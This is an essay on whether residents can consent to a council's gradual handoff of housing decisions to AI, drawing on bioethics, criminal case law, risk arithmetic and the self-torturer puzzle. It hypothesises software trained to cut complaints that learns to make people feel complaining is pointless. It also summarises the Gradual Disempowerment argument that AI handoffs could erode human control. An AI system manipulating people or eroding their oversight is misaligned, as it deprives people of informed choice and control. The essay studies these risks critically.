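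Residents differ in the same way. A family that has spent years on the housing list may be desperate for any change, while a tenant who likes dealing with the housing office is more like the saxophonist. If other cities had let software rank applications and published careful results, the family could use those results much as Villiger's patients use clinical trials. But nobody can give even one of his four estimates for the whole trajectory of handing decisions to AI. The council could also try the ordinary treatment first and hire more staff.

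### Ignorance, autonomy and consent

Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, respond to Villiger's general argument in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. Sakr (2025), in *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, discusses Joona Räsänen's claim that abortion is a transformative experience, one that can alter a person's values, identity and outlook. Anyone who thought that people can't consent without knowing how an experience will change them could use this claim as a reason to refuse women an abortion, which makes the worry about paternalism concrete. *Advance research directives* considers a more radical solution, which is to treat consent as a speech act that changes what people may do to one another and is valid regardless of how much the patient understands. If consent required only that act, the council's residents might commit themselves to almost anything by ticking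 a box.

Most of these arguments assume that ignorance makes a choice less autonomous. Taylor (2024) rejects this assumption in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, holding that a person is autonomous if they direct their own decisions. He gives the example of Seamus, a Scot who knew raccoons only from Disney cartoons and thought they were a few inches long. When Seamus met ordinary raccoons in America, he called the police to report monsters. Taylor argues that the decision to call was still entirely Seamus's own, whatever size raccoons really are.

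Taylor thinks ignorance can still defeat consent. He imagines a patient whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin on purpose. She agrees to a lung biopsy, believing the doctor will pass a tube down her throat, but the doctor, unaware of her mistake, makes an incision. She directed her own decision but did not consent to being cut. Taylor explains that people consent on the condition that the world is a certain way. If a fact they don't know about the procedure would have made them refuse, that condition fails and they have not consented. He makes an exception for facts about alternatives. Someone who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack was available has still consented to date Jill.

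This helps Villiger less than it first seems to. A surrogate who knows little about what will happen still makes a choice that is her own, but her consent can fail because of something that neither she nor her doctor could have known when she signed. The council would have the same problem if it treated the ticked box at stage 1 as consent to everything later. Some residents would never accept a machine's decision about who gets a home. On Taylor's account, they have not consented to stage 3, however honest the leaflet was, and the council cannot tell at stage 1 how many of them there are.

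### Steinberg's institutional answer

Steinberg's *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) concludes that informed consent is impossible for AI systems that can change how they operate over time. People often have to accept terms and conditions before using an AI service, but they cannot know what such a system will have become in a few years. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance. OpenAI's switch to cheaper models for some of the Dots' tasks is a mild example, although the company made that change, not the system itself.

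*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that the difficulty comes from what people normally rely on when they consent: a particular purpose, a reasonable idea of the outcome, and a way to withdraw. A system that keeps developing can undermine the first two even if nobody hides anything.

Radical ignorance also exists outside AI, in settings where people do seem able to consent. Steinberg attributes the difference to the institutions around the choice, and argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed where those institutions protect people's autonomy. *Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* presents a similar idea, drawing on the republican tradition in political philosophy, where freedom means not living under another's domination. It proposes that patients may consent to some medical AI whose workings nobody can inspect, if they learn what part it plays in their care and their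 decision remains voluntary.

Marriage and medicine give some idea of what such institutions would have to do. A wedding makes clear to both partners that they are committing to something unknown. In long-term psychotherapy, patients learn more as the treatment goes on and can leave. The psychedelic trials exclude people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, and the clinician owes a duty of care to everyone admitted. People still can't know in advance what the experience will be like, but these practices limit the harm that can come from not knowing.

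Institutional protection suits the council better than a longer leaflet would, at least for the early stages. It is less dependable at stage 5, where the system revises the rules it works by. Marriage law stays roughly the same while a marriage changes the couple, but the council's system may change the rules that were supposed to make up for residents' ignorance.

### When the system shapes what people want

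Consent to an AI handoff ought to be easier than consent to psychedelic therapy, because the therapy can change someone in an afternoon, whereas a handoff would change residents slowly, if at all. Villiger distinguishes sudden transformations from cumulative ones, such as a new relationship or a course of psychotherapy, in which people can reconsider after each part and stop if they dislike where it is going.

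However, the person who reconsiders may already have changed. Jacobs quotes Saks and Golshan on psychoanalysis, where patients develop feelings towards the analyst, called transference, that they cannot understand until it happens. By then they are "already too caught" in it to be free to consent or decline. Saks and Golshan compare this to a religious conversion, after which the convert no longer wants to go back. Similarly, residents who have had quick, polite letters from a machine for ten years may no longer see why anyone would want an appointment with a housing officer, so they would be less inclined to object even though they still could.

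Villiger's objection to paternalism applies fully when a subscriber wants to hand their own inbox to a Dot, because forbidding it would override a choice about their own life. It applies much less to someone who tells the council to keep its staff, since residents would remain free to use AI in their own affairs. His point that nobody can owe information that does not exist is also weaker here, because the council is partly responsible for its own ignorance. Unlike a doctor, who cannot decide how a surrogate will feel, councillors can decide whether to go beyond letters and can tell residents what they have decided.

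Jacobs's worry, however, is stronger when the decision is handed to AI. A company that sells housing software benefits if residents come to prefer it, whereas pregnancy changes what some women want without anyone having designed it to make them glad they agreed.

Taylor offers a test for when that sort of influence is wrong. He compares three doctors who each leave a patient unaware that a drug for high blood pressure can cause sexual side effects. The first lies so that the patient will take the drug, and the second doesn't know about the side effects. The third knows about them but hands over an incomplete list out of laziness and doesn't care whether the patient takes the drug. According to Taylor, only the liar takes over the patient's decision, because only she set out to control it.

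If the software company tried several versions of a letter and kept whichever one misled the most residents into accepting stage 2, it would be in the liar's position. If residents just got used to the software, nobody would have taken over their decisions, and on Taylor's account they would still be autonomous. But if the company trained the software to reduce complaints, the software might make fewer mistakes, or it might learn to write letters that make people feel that complaining is pointless. The second result could happen without anyone at the company intending it, so it would probably pass Taylor's test, even though residents would have lost much the same thing as the patient whose doctor lied. The test seems too narrow for systems that can steer people without anyone deciding that they should.

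This affects how much weight the council can give residents' agreement at different stages. At stage 1 the system has not yet influenced what residents want, but they don't know what it will become. By stage 4 they know far more about it, but the council can no longer be sure that the letters the system has been sending them haven't influenced their approval.

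## Is agreeing to a risk the same as agreeing to what happens?

The council could stop trying to describe where its housing software will lead, and ask residents to accept the risk instead. If a resident ticks a box saying "I understand that this involves risks" and later loses a home because of the software, the council may reply that the resident knew this could happen.

### Exposure, complaint and harm

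That reply treats three kinds of acceptance as one. A person can permit someone to expose them to a risk, give up any complaint if harm follows, or be willing for the harm itself to happen.

A person can permit a risk, give up a complaint about the harm, or welcome the outcome without doing either of the other two. A taxi passenger permits the driver to expose them to the ordinary dangers of the road, but has not agreed to a crash or promised not to sue. A pedestrian injured by a speeding car may settle out of court and so give up their complaint, though they never permitted the danger or wanted the injury. A man who has long wanted to get rid of his shed may be glad when a neighbour's careless bonfire burns it down, but he never permitted the bonfire and can still claim compensation.

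In most agreements, people both permit an act and accept a result. A patient who needs an amputation permits the operation and accepts the loss of the leg, but still has every right to complain if the surgeon takes off the wrong one.

### Running a risk of infection

In *R v Dica* (2004), the English Court of Appeal had to separate agreeing to a risk from agreeing to the harm that results. Mohammed Dica had known since 1995 that he had HIV. Two women who had unprotected sex with him later tested positive. They said he never told them about his HIV, but he told the police that he did. Prosecutors alleged that he had recklessly caused serious harm, not that he meant to infect anyone. The trial judge ruled that it made no difference whether the women knew, because the House of Lords had held, in a case about extreme sadomasochism, that people could not consent to such serious harm. The jury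 convicted him.

The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because it thought it mattered a great deal whether the women knew about Dica's condition. If he had hidden it, they had consented to sex but not to the risk of infection, but if they had known and willingly taken the chance, he had a defence. The judges said such partners were prepared to run "the risk - not the certainty" of infection. Someone who deliberately infects a willing partner has no such defence.

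The judges imagined a Catholic couple, one of whom has HIV, whose consciences forbid them to use condoms. Both know that the other partner could be infected, and they hope it won't happen. The judges did not think a court should make them choose between their sex life and their faith. They also found it odd to punish people for knowingly taking this risk when a parent is allowed to kiss goodnight a child who has a serious contagious illness.

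English law excuses a person who passes on an illness if the other person agreed to the risk of catching it, but not if they agreed to be infected deliberately, even though the illness is the same. This doesn't prove that nobody can agree to a harm, because the ban on consenting to deliberate injury is a matter of public policy. The judges acknowledged exceptions, such as surgery and boxing, that have shifted over time.

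### A general hazard and a hidden fact

A year later, the Court of Appeal heard a harder case, *R v Konzani (Feston)* (2005). The defendant had known since November 2000 that he had HIV, but he told none of his three sexual partners and infected them all. His barrister argued that by agreeing to unprotected sex, they had agreed to all its risks, including HIV.

There was some evidence that the women had consented to the risk. One accepted in cross-examination that she had taken a risk of catching HIV, though she said she had not thought about it at the time because she trusted the defendant. Another had joked that she hoped he had no disease, and he had answered, "Don't be stupid." The jury still found that none of the three had consented to the risk, and the appeal judges upheld the convictions. The judges distinguished running a risk from consenting to it. They held, in a passage reproduced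 in Weait's *Knowledge, Autonomy and Consent*, that a partner "cannot give an informed consent to something of which she is ignorant".

Weait, a legal scholar, thinks this is faulty logic. A person who agrees to unprotected sex with someone whose HIV status they don't know arguably consents to the risk. The judges accepted that a partner might learn of the infection without being told by the defendant, for example from knowing him while he was in hospital. But Weait objects that they did not allow for someone who consciously suspects that a partner is infected and goes ahead anyway. He also worries that the ruling encourages people to leave their own protection to others.

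He is right about the person who consciously suspects. But most people who sleep with a partner of unknown status rely on the chance that the partner isn't infected. Konzani was infected and knew it, so his partners were taking a much larger risk than they had reason to think, and he could have told them.

Prosecutors in England and Wales still follow the judges. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Intentional or Reckless Sexual Transmission of Infection*, consent is a defence only if the partner knew of the specific risk, consciously thought about it and decided to take it.

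### Voluntary assumption of risk

Private claims for compensation raise the same issue. English law has a defence called *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong". It defeats the whole claim, but the defendant must show that the injured person knew the nature and extent of the particular risk and freely agreed to take it. The Court of Appeal applied it to a man who chose to fly with a drunken pilot and was injured when the plane crashed. He had accepted the risk of a crash, though he presumably would not have agreed to the crash itself.

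American courts at first paid much less attention to what people knew or how freely they chose (Simons, 2002, *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*). In a Massachusetts case from 1900, a worker complained that a rack of hatchets was dangerous, and his employer told him to use it or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and he lost his claim because he had supposedly assumed the risk. Later courts required that the person had known of the specific danger. In a famous 1929 case, a visitor to Coney Island broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt designed to make people fall over. He had seen others fall before he got on, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing that "the timorous may stay at home," ruled against him.

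Many scholars would like to abolish the assumption of risk defence. They argue that it adds little, because a court can ask whether the defendant was careless and divide the loss if both sides were. It also tends to count against people with few choices, such as the worker who needed his job. *Assumption of Risk, After All* (Dorfman, 2014) sets out a more basic objection, that someone who chooses to face a danger has not agreed to release the person who created it from liability.

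Dorfman replies that no such release is necessary. In his view, someone who freely chooses to face a danger cannot complain about the resulting harm, because it comes about through their own freedom. He compares this to a citizen who votes for a talented but unreliable candidate and then cannot complain about the candidate's unjust immigration policy. The comparison is not very persuasive, because the voter can surely still object that the policy is unjust, even if she has no grounds for complaining that her representative turned out to be unreliable.

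Simons agrees with the critics that the traditional defence was far too broad, but he thinks the idea behind it is sound in two situations. In the first, the injured person actually preferred the careless option to the careful one the other party could have provided, like a passenger who urges the driver to speed. In the second, the injured person insisted on dealing with someone who could have refused, like a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift.

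A later complaint would be strange in those cases, but few of the council's residents fit either description. A family on the housing list may put up with poorly tested software because the council offers nothing else, though they would rather the council tested it. And residents did not plead with a reluctant council to install the software.

### Why a patient does not accept a careless surgeon

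Jerry Canterbury's surgeon knew that about one back operation in a hundred led to paralysis. If he had told Canterbury this and Canterbury had agreed to the operation, Canterbury would have accepted the risk that surgery goes wrong even when done properly. His consent would not have covered a surgeon who operated drunk, because he was agreeing to competent care and drunkenness adds a danger beyond the one-in-a-hundred risk. Judges reason similarly about injuries in contact sports. In *Regina v Barnes*, they asked whether what happened went beyond the risk a player could reasonably be expected to have accepted.

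A patient might still try to sign away the complaint separately. Simons notes that in America a health club's waiver can bind a member even if she did not know about the hazard that later injures her. She can therefore give up her complaint about a risk she never knowingly accepted.

In England a waiver like that would fail. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents anyone from using a contract or notice to escape liability for negligently causing death or injury. It adds that agreeing to such a notice does not in itself show that a person accepted any risk. The Court of Appeal applied the Act in *Hongchi Xiao v R* (July 2026). Danielle Carr-Gomm, a 71-year-old with type 1 diabetes, died after she stopped taking insulin during a week-long workshop on healing by slapping and stretching. She had signed an "assumption of risk agreement" that released the workshop's leader from any duty to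 her. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and the appeal judges upheld the conviction. They held that the form had no effect if his negligence had caused her death. They also said that such forms do harm even when they are void, because injured people may wrongly assume that they have no remedy.

Losing a place on a housing list is not a physical injury, and for other kinds of loss the Act allows a reasonable notice to exclude liability for negligence. A council that wanted residents to give up their complaints would still have to say so in the leaflet, because the word "risks" is not enough.

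### Why exposure needs permission, and how much of it people can permit

Suppose someone puts a revolver with one bullet in it to a sleeping stranger's head, pulls the trigger, and the chamber is empty. The stranger never finds out. Almost everyone thinks that the gunman did something wrong, yet it is hard to say what harm he caused. One philosophical answer is that people have an interest in their own autonomy, which others affect simply by imposing a risk on them. On that view, an applicant can object to having an untested system rank them even if it happens to put them in the right place. Someone who thinks that only physical or financial harm matters would say that this applicant has lost nothing. (The view can't mean that every risk requires permission, or nobody could drive past a pedestrian, but risks to people who never agreed are a separate problem.)

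Some bioethicists think it would make no difference if the stranger were awake and said yes. They imagine a study in which ten competent adults agree to a 50% risk of death for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. If the illness is common enough, the expected benefit to patients could outweigh the expected deaths. They still consider the study unacceptable, because they think consent cannot make so large a risk permissible.

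They give two possible reasons. People make mistakes, so they may be better off if they cannot consent to a risk that is hardly ever worth taking. Running the study might also fail to respect the participants, even if they asked for it. Neither reason sets an exact limit, so they suggest comparing a risk with others that people are already allowed to accept. Estimates of the risk of death from a kidney biopsy range from about 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 1,000. Donating a kidney kills between 3 and 6 donors in 10,000. Since adults are allowed to donate a kidney, the bioethicists conclude that adults may also consent to a biopsy for research.

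Libertarians reply that competent adults have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, and that nobody else should limit the risks they take. But if there is a limit, a review board cannot apply it without estimating the risk, and nobody can estimate the risk of the council's whole trajectory.

### A thousand people and a one per cent risk

Suppose 1,000 people each accept a 1% risk of an injury, a figure based on a long record of similar cases. If the injuries occur independently, about ten people will be injured. The chance that nobody is injured is 0.99^1000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. Whoever organises the activity can be almost certain that somebody will get hurt, even though each participant has a 99% chance of being fine.

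None of the ten chose to be injured, and any of them would have refused if the organiser had known beforehand who would be hurt and had asked them. But each agreed to the risk. If the organiser was careful and the figure was right, they cannot complain that they were exposed to it without permission. They may still have a claim to help or compensation, because agreeing to the risk did not settle who would pay for the losses.

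Now suppose the organiser knew the risk was 3% but told everyone it was 1%. About thirty of the 1,000 people will suffer the injury. Nobody can tell which of them would have escaped it at 1%, but that doesn't affect whether they consented. All 1,000 have a complaint, including the 970 or so who will come to no harm, because the organiser exposed them to a greater risk than they accepted.

Even an accurate percentage may not show whether people would be injured separately or all at once. If all 1,000 participants depend on the same software, a single fault might injure everyone. With a 1% chance of such a fault, each person's risk is still 1% and the average number of injuries is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A city should care about this difference even if a cautious participant might not.

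If nobody knows the odds, there is less to agree to. People can still accept a gamble if they know the most they can lose. Someone might sensibly buy a lottery ticket for $2 without any idea of their chances. They can also agree to a named kind of harm, such as a delayed reply, without knowing how often it will occur. But if they know neither the odds, nor the possible harms, nor any upper limit on the loss, the only thing left for them to permit is the act in front of them. For the council's residents, that is having software answer their letters. (Even a known 1% means something different if people face it again and again, as they might over the council's five stages.)

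### What the residents have given up

A resident who ticks the box about risks has permitted the council to use the software for letters. They have also accepted the kind of mistake such software makes even when the council runs it carefully, such as a reply that misses the point. They still have grounds for complaint if the council runs it badly. The leaflet didn't mention losing a home or letting the system rank applicants, so the resident hasn't agreed to either.

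The council's position is much worse if it knew more than it told residents. Suppose the supplier had warned it that the software misread one in twenty letters from people writing in a second language, and the council left this out. Residents knew that software makes mistakes, much as Konzani's partners knew that unprotected sex can spread disease. By the judges' reasoning, that general knowledge is not consent to the specific risk the council didn't disclose. The same would be true if the councillors already had a draft plan for stage 2 and didn't mention it. The law on infection doesn't apply to housing letters, but morally the council has less excuse for its silence than Konzani did, because people with HIV can suffer badly when others find out, whereas the council would mainly be avoiding awkward questions.

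Councillors who know of no such problem and have no such plan are more like someone who has HIV without knowing it. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge that person, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but the person's partner still has not agreed to be infected.

Choosing not to find out about a risk does not always count as not knowing about it. The Crown Prosecution Service says that people who avoid a test may still face prosecution if the circumstances show that they knew they were infected, for instance because a clinician had given them a preliminary diagnosis and advised a test to confirm it. If the supplier has already offered the council its ranking software, the councillors cannot claim to know nothing about stage 2 just because they did not read the brochure.

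## Does agreeing to each step amount to agreeing to where the steps lead?

Suppose instead that before each of the five stages, the council accurately describes the next change to the housing system, asks residents, and goes ahead only because they all agree. No real council gets unanimity, but assuming it keeps the question simple. Some years later, the system sets the housing budget and revises its own rules. A resident complains that she never agreed to live under such an arrangement, and the council produces the five forms she signed.

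### The case for adding up the steps

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for the council's side in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," he wrote. In his main example, everyone starts with whatever share of wealth the reader considers fair. A million people then happily pay 25 cents each to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick asks who could complain, since each fan chose to hand over the money. Restoring the original shares would mean repeatedly stopping people from spending their money as they liked.

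The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2009) replies in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* that the fans agreed to pay for a game and may never have thought about what their payments would add up to. A very rich man can have power over other people, and some fans might have kept their 25 cents if they had foreseen this. Cohen would accept Nozick's principle only where people would still have agreed if they had known the results.

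Cohen (2009), in *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, also complains that Nozick applies his principle without arguing for it. Cohen imagines someone who sells a diamond for very little because both seller and buyer think it is glass. Nobody lied or used force, but most people would think it unfair of the buyer to keep the diamond after learning what it was.

Taken literally, Cohen's test is too strict. Anyone who loses a fair bet would have refused it had they known the result, and so would anyone injured after accepting a 1% risk of injury. A more reasonable test is whether people knew what sort of result to expect and roughly how likely it was. Chamberlain's fans could have worked that out by multiplying 25 cents by a million, but the council's residents had no figures to make such an estimate at stage 1.

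Even if Nozick is right, his argument doesn't prove as much as the council wants. He argues that the fans have no grounds to complain about Chamberlain's wealth, but he doesn't claim they agreed to it. The fans' part also ended when they paid, whereas the council makes decisions about residents' homes every week and needs permission to continue.

### Which description people agreed to

People consent to an act under a particular description, as did the man who let a physician examine him for cancer. In *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, Lillehammer calls consent "referentially opaque" for this reason. His example is letting a student take "some" of his books. In formal logic "some" is compatible with "all", but the student still may not take all of them.

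Suppose the form for stage 3 said that the system would decide housing applications from 1 March. That spring, the last officers who knew how to decide applications left, and the council did not replace them. Stage 3 was therefore also the step after which no one could run the housing office without the system, but the resident had agreed only to what the form described.

This argument can go too far, because every act has countless true descriptions and no form can list them all. A resident can't withdraw her consent on the grounds that nobody told her the software's programmers worked on a Tuesday. Lillehammer answers that people share expectations about what a given yes covers, including what happens if something unforeseen comes up. Most people would expect to be told if a change will be very hard to undo, so the resident has a fair complaint about stage 3 if the council could see that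 its officers were leaving.

If thirty students each ask Lillehammer for one book from his shelf and he always says yes, he may end up with no books, but no student has wronged him. If one student asks thirty times, having planned from the start to take everything, he can fairly object that she hid what she was really asking for. A council with no plan is more like the thirty students, while a software company is like the one student if it sells its product in small upgrades because it expects residents to refuse the whole.

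### The self-torturer

A series of agreements can go wrong even when there is no hidden plan and no information is missing. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that runs an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. Once a week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one, and every turn earns him $10,000. He may never turn it down.

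Each week it seems sensible to turn up the dial, since he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to be rid of the device. Although he preferred each setting to the one before it, he prefers the first setting to the last.

If each turn really was reasonable, then a series of reasonable choices can take someone where they never wanted to go. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that defenders of orthodox rational choice theory have to hold that at least one turn was a mistake, even though the man could not feel which one. This dispute makes little difference to consent, because the man said yes 1,000 times and never wanted setting 1,000.

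The man was also better informed than any resident could be. He knew the rules and the payments, and at the start of each week he could try out different settings before the dial went back to where it had been. Residents can't try out stage 5 to see whether they like it. But the case suggests that even if they could, and the council told them everything, they might still agree, one step at a time, to an arrangement they would have rejected as a whole.

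Philosophers disagree about where the man went wrong. The usual answer is that he should choose a stopping point at the start, say setting 300, and stick to it. White objects that this doesn't explain the mistake of someone who makes no plan and just assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad. Such a man has no plan to abandon, but he has clearly gone wrong if he ends up at 1,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the fault in the whole pattern of choices. The man can ruin his life without any single turn being irrational, just as a writer can fail to finish a book even though there was no particular afternoon when she had to write. White would instead judge the man's choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted one.

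White's view is the most useful for the council. The councillors expected to stop at letters but never decided where to stop, so they resemble the man without a plan. On White's view, they can't defend stage 5 by pointing out that they never crossed a line they had set.

Any limit people set on handing decisions to AI will be somewhat arbitrary. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies Quinn's puzzle to climate change, where one drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car makes no meaningful difference and the same reasoning applies to the next drive. It points out that the reasons for choosing a particular number are often too vague to rule out going slightly over it. If the council limited its system to deciding 100 applications a month, nobody could explain why 101 would be too many, but the council would still be better off with the limit than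 without one.

### Ten steps at 2% each

The self-torturer's pain is certain to grow, whereas a handoff to AI may do no harm. But even small risks build up over a series of handoffs. Suppose the council reaches stage 5 through ten handoffs, each with a 2% chance of a serious loss, such as a fault that wrongly strikes hundreds of families off the housing list. If the ten risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one serious loss. For *n* independent steps, each with a chance *p* of serious loss, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

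A resident who would refuse an 18% risk might accept every one of these handoffs. When the council asks her about the tenth, she has already agreed to the other nine, and the new risk is again only 2%.

The 2% figure is invented, and the council has no records from which to get a real one. If it can honestly say only that the chance at each step is between 0.5% and 5%, the chance over ten steps is between about 5% and 40%. Many people would accept a 5% chance to get a house sooner, but few would accept 40%.

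The steps may not be independent, either. If all ten handoffs depend on the same software, one hidden fault could make them all fail together, and the overall chance of a loss could be as low as 2%. As long as 2% is the right figure for each step, the total can't exceed 20%, the sum of the ten risks. The total can go much higher if one handoff makes the next more dangerous, for example by leaving fewer officers to catch mistakes. It can also fall if the council learns from each handoff before making another. The last two rows below show how much it matters when the risk at each step changes, assuming nothing has gone wrong so far.

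| Chance of a serious loss at each handoff | Chance of at least one in ten handoffs |
|---|---|
| 0.5% each time | 5% |
| 2% each time | 18% |
| 5% each time | 40% |
| 2% at first, then one percentage point more each time | 49% |
| 2% at first, then half as much each time | 4% |

So the council would need to know whether its handoffs are making later ones safer or more dangerous, and it could not learn that from the 2% on each form.

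### How one step changes the next choice

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that handing decisions over to AI can weaken people's control over later handoffs. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If AI did most of that work, companies and governments would have less need to keep people content. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits, for instance, would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This could happen without an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

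They call one of the mechanisms "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, even before AI can do it well, and this makes the takeover more likely. At stage 2 the council might decide there is no point in hiring trainee housing officers, and by stage 4 the experienced ones have retired. Residents who could choose between software and staff at stage 1 now have to choose between software and an office that nobody can run. They may sensibly choose the software, but only because the council's earlier steps have removed the alternative.

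Competition can have the same effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that don't. A council is under less pressure because no rival will take its residents, although its voters may ask why the next city houses people more cheaply. Dependence can also grow without outside competition. The OpenAI staff who said they would give up colleagues for access to the best agents presumably didn't feel that way before they had used any.

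The effects may also spread from one part of society to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion, so that people come to want more workers replaced. Residents' wishes could also shift as they get used to the system's letters.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and perhaps in extinction. These outcomes are much less certain than the mechanisms, because they depend on AI becoming a better substitute for people at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that earlier waves of automation left for them, and on people failing to respond in time. But stepwise consent can go wrong long before that, even if all that happens is that one housing office loses the people who knew how to run it.

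Each handoff does not have to follow from the last. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its growing abilities. For example, a council could buy software that can decide applications but use it only for letters.

### Do people hand over more as they go?

The best measurements come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users have to approve each of its actions, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

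Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users now watch for trouble instead of checking every action, and have not necessarily given up oversight. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts it less favourably, reporting that experienced users grant the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

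This is a different relationship from the one these users started with, though Anthropic may well be right that it is a sensible way to supervise software. Instead of approving each action beforehand, users interrupt when they object to work that has already begun. Any action they miss goes ahead without their specific agreement.

Anthropic found that the longest stretches of work also grew. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also played a part. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

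These figures don't show that any particular person drifted into delegating more. People who complete 750 sessions in a few months are heavy users, and they may have been keener to delegate from the start. Their trust may also be justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Programmers can also usually undo what an agent has done. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. About half of the actions in that sample were in software engineering.

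Still, the results fit the pattern the council should expect. Nobody asked these users to decide how much independence the agent should have after 750 sessions. They also had plenty of time to form habits. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A council officer who approves the system's rankings one by one in the first month could easily be approving them in batches a year later, even if the council never moved to stage 3.

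### Careers and marriages

The council has a good reply to this. People enter most of the important parts of their lives one step at a time. A surgeon may have agreed at eighteen only to study biology, and a married couple may at first have agreed only to have dinner. Nobody says that the surgeon never consented to her career, or that the marriage is invalid because the couple couldn't foresee it at their first dinner.

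Going step by step can also be much better than deciding everything at once. The medical student sees operations before she chooses surgery. After a year of letters from the software, residents know how often it gets things wrong, which nobody could have told them at stage 1. If the council uses what it learns to make each handoff safer, the risk over the whole series can stay close to the risk of the first few steps.

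But the surgeon's career is her own because at thirty-five she knows what the work is like, could do something else, and carries on, not because of what she chose at eighteen. If someone asked whether she had agreed to be a surgeon, she would point to her decision to carry on, not to her biology course. By the same reasoning, the council can't treat its five forms as together giving consent to the arrangement at stage 5. If residents have consented to that arrangement, they did so on the fifth form, and the other four matter only for what people learned along the way.

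The reply therefore works when people learn something between steps that bears on the next one, and the steps already taken leave them able to act on it. They also need to judge the whole arrangement against where they began. If they compare each stage only with the one before, they are in the self-torturer's position, where the next turn of the dial always seems acceptable.

The move from letters to ranking could meet these conditions. The council could have its officers rank the same applications by hand for a year, publish how their rankings differed from the system's, and keep enough officers to return to ranking by hand if residents disliked the results. The conditions would be harder to meet for the budget, because residents can learn little from good letters and fair rankings about how a system will divide money between repairs and new homes, and a bad division might take years to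 notice. At stage 5 the system would also revise the standards residents had used to judge its earlier work. Unless someone outside the system kept the old standards and could still apply them, residents might have no reliable way to learn from their five years of experience.

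## Is one broad consent at the start enough?

Even together, the council's five forms did not give it residents' consent to stage 5. The council might do better to ask residents once, at the start, for permission to make later decisions about the system on their behalf. Medical researchers already do something like this. Between 2006 and 2010, half a million people gave samples and health information to UK Biobank without knowing which studies would use them.

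### Why biobanks cannot describe the research

A biobank stores human samples and health data for research. It collects samples before anyone has planned most of the studies that will use them, so it can't describe those studies to donors the way a researcher can describe a single trial. According to *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019), the same samples may be used in dozens or even hundreds of new projects a year, for decades. Some of those projects will use methods that didn't exist when the donors gave their samples.

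Donors who give specific consent agree to one described study, and the biobank has to ask again before the next. Donors who give broad consent agree once to a range of future studies, within limits and under a system of oversight that the biobank describes beforehand. Blanket consent covers any future use, without limits.

People often confuse broad consent with blanket consent. Hansson (2008), in *Ethics and biobanks*, points out that a donor who gives broad consent to biomedical research has not agreed to let the police or immigration investigators use the sample. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. The American survey *Understanding the Public’s Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* used "blanket consent" for open-ended consent to research that a committee would review, which others would call broad consent.

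Most biobanks use some form of broad consent, partly for practical reasons. Asking donors again before every study takes money away from research. Some donors never reply, which can bias the results, and others get so tired of the requests that they agree without thinking. These are good reasons for a biobank to prefer broad consent, but they don't show that it is enough.

### Letting someone else order

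The bioethicist Mark Sheehan gave broad consent a better defence in 2011. He argued that autonomy includes deciding who will decide, so donors don't give up any autonomy by leaving the choice of studies to a committee. In his example, Fred is called away from the table at a restaurant and lets a companion order his meal. Fred doesn't know what he will eat, but the companion hasn't taken the decision away from him, because Fred chose to let someone else make it.

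Before he delegates, Fred needs to know how his companion will choose, by what values and to what ends, though he doesn't need to know that she will order the fish. He can leave the table happily if she is going to pick whatever she thinks he would enjoy, but he would want to know if she plans to order the cheapest dish or put him on a diet.

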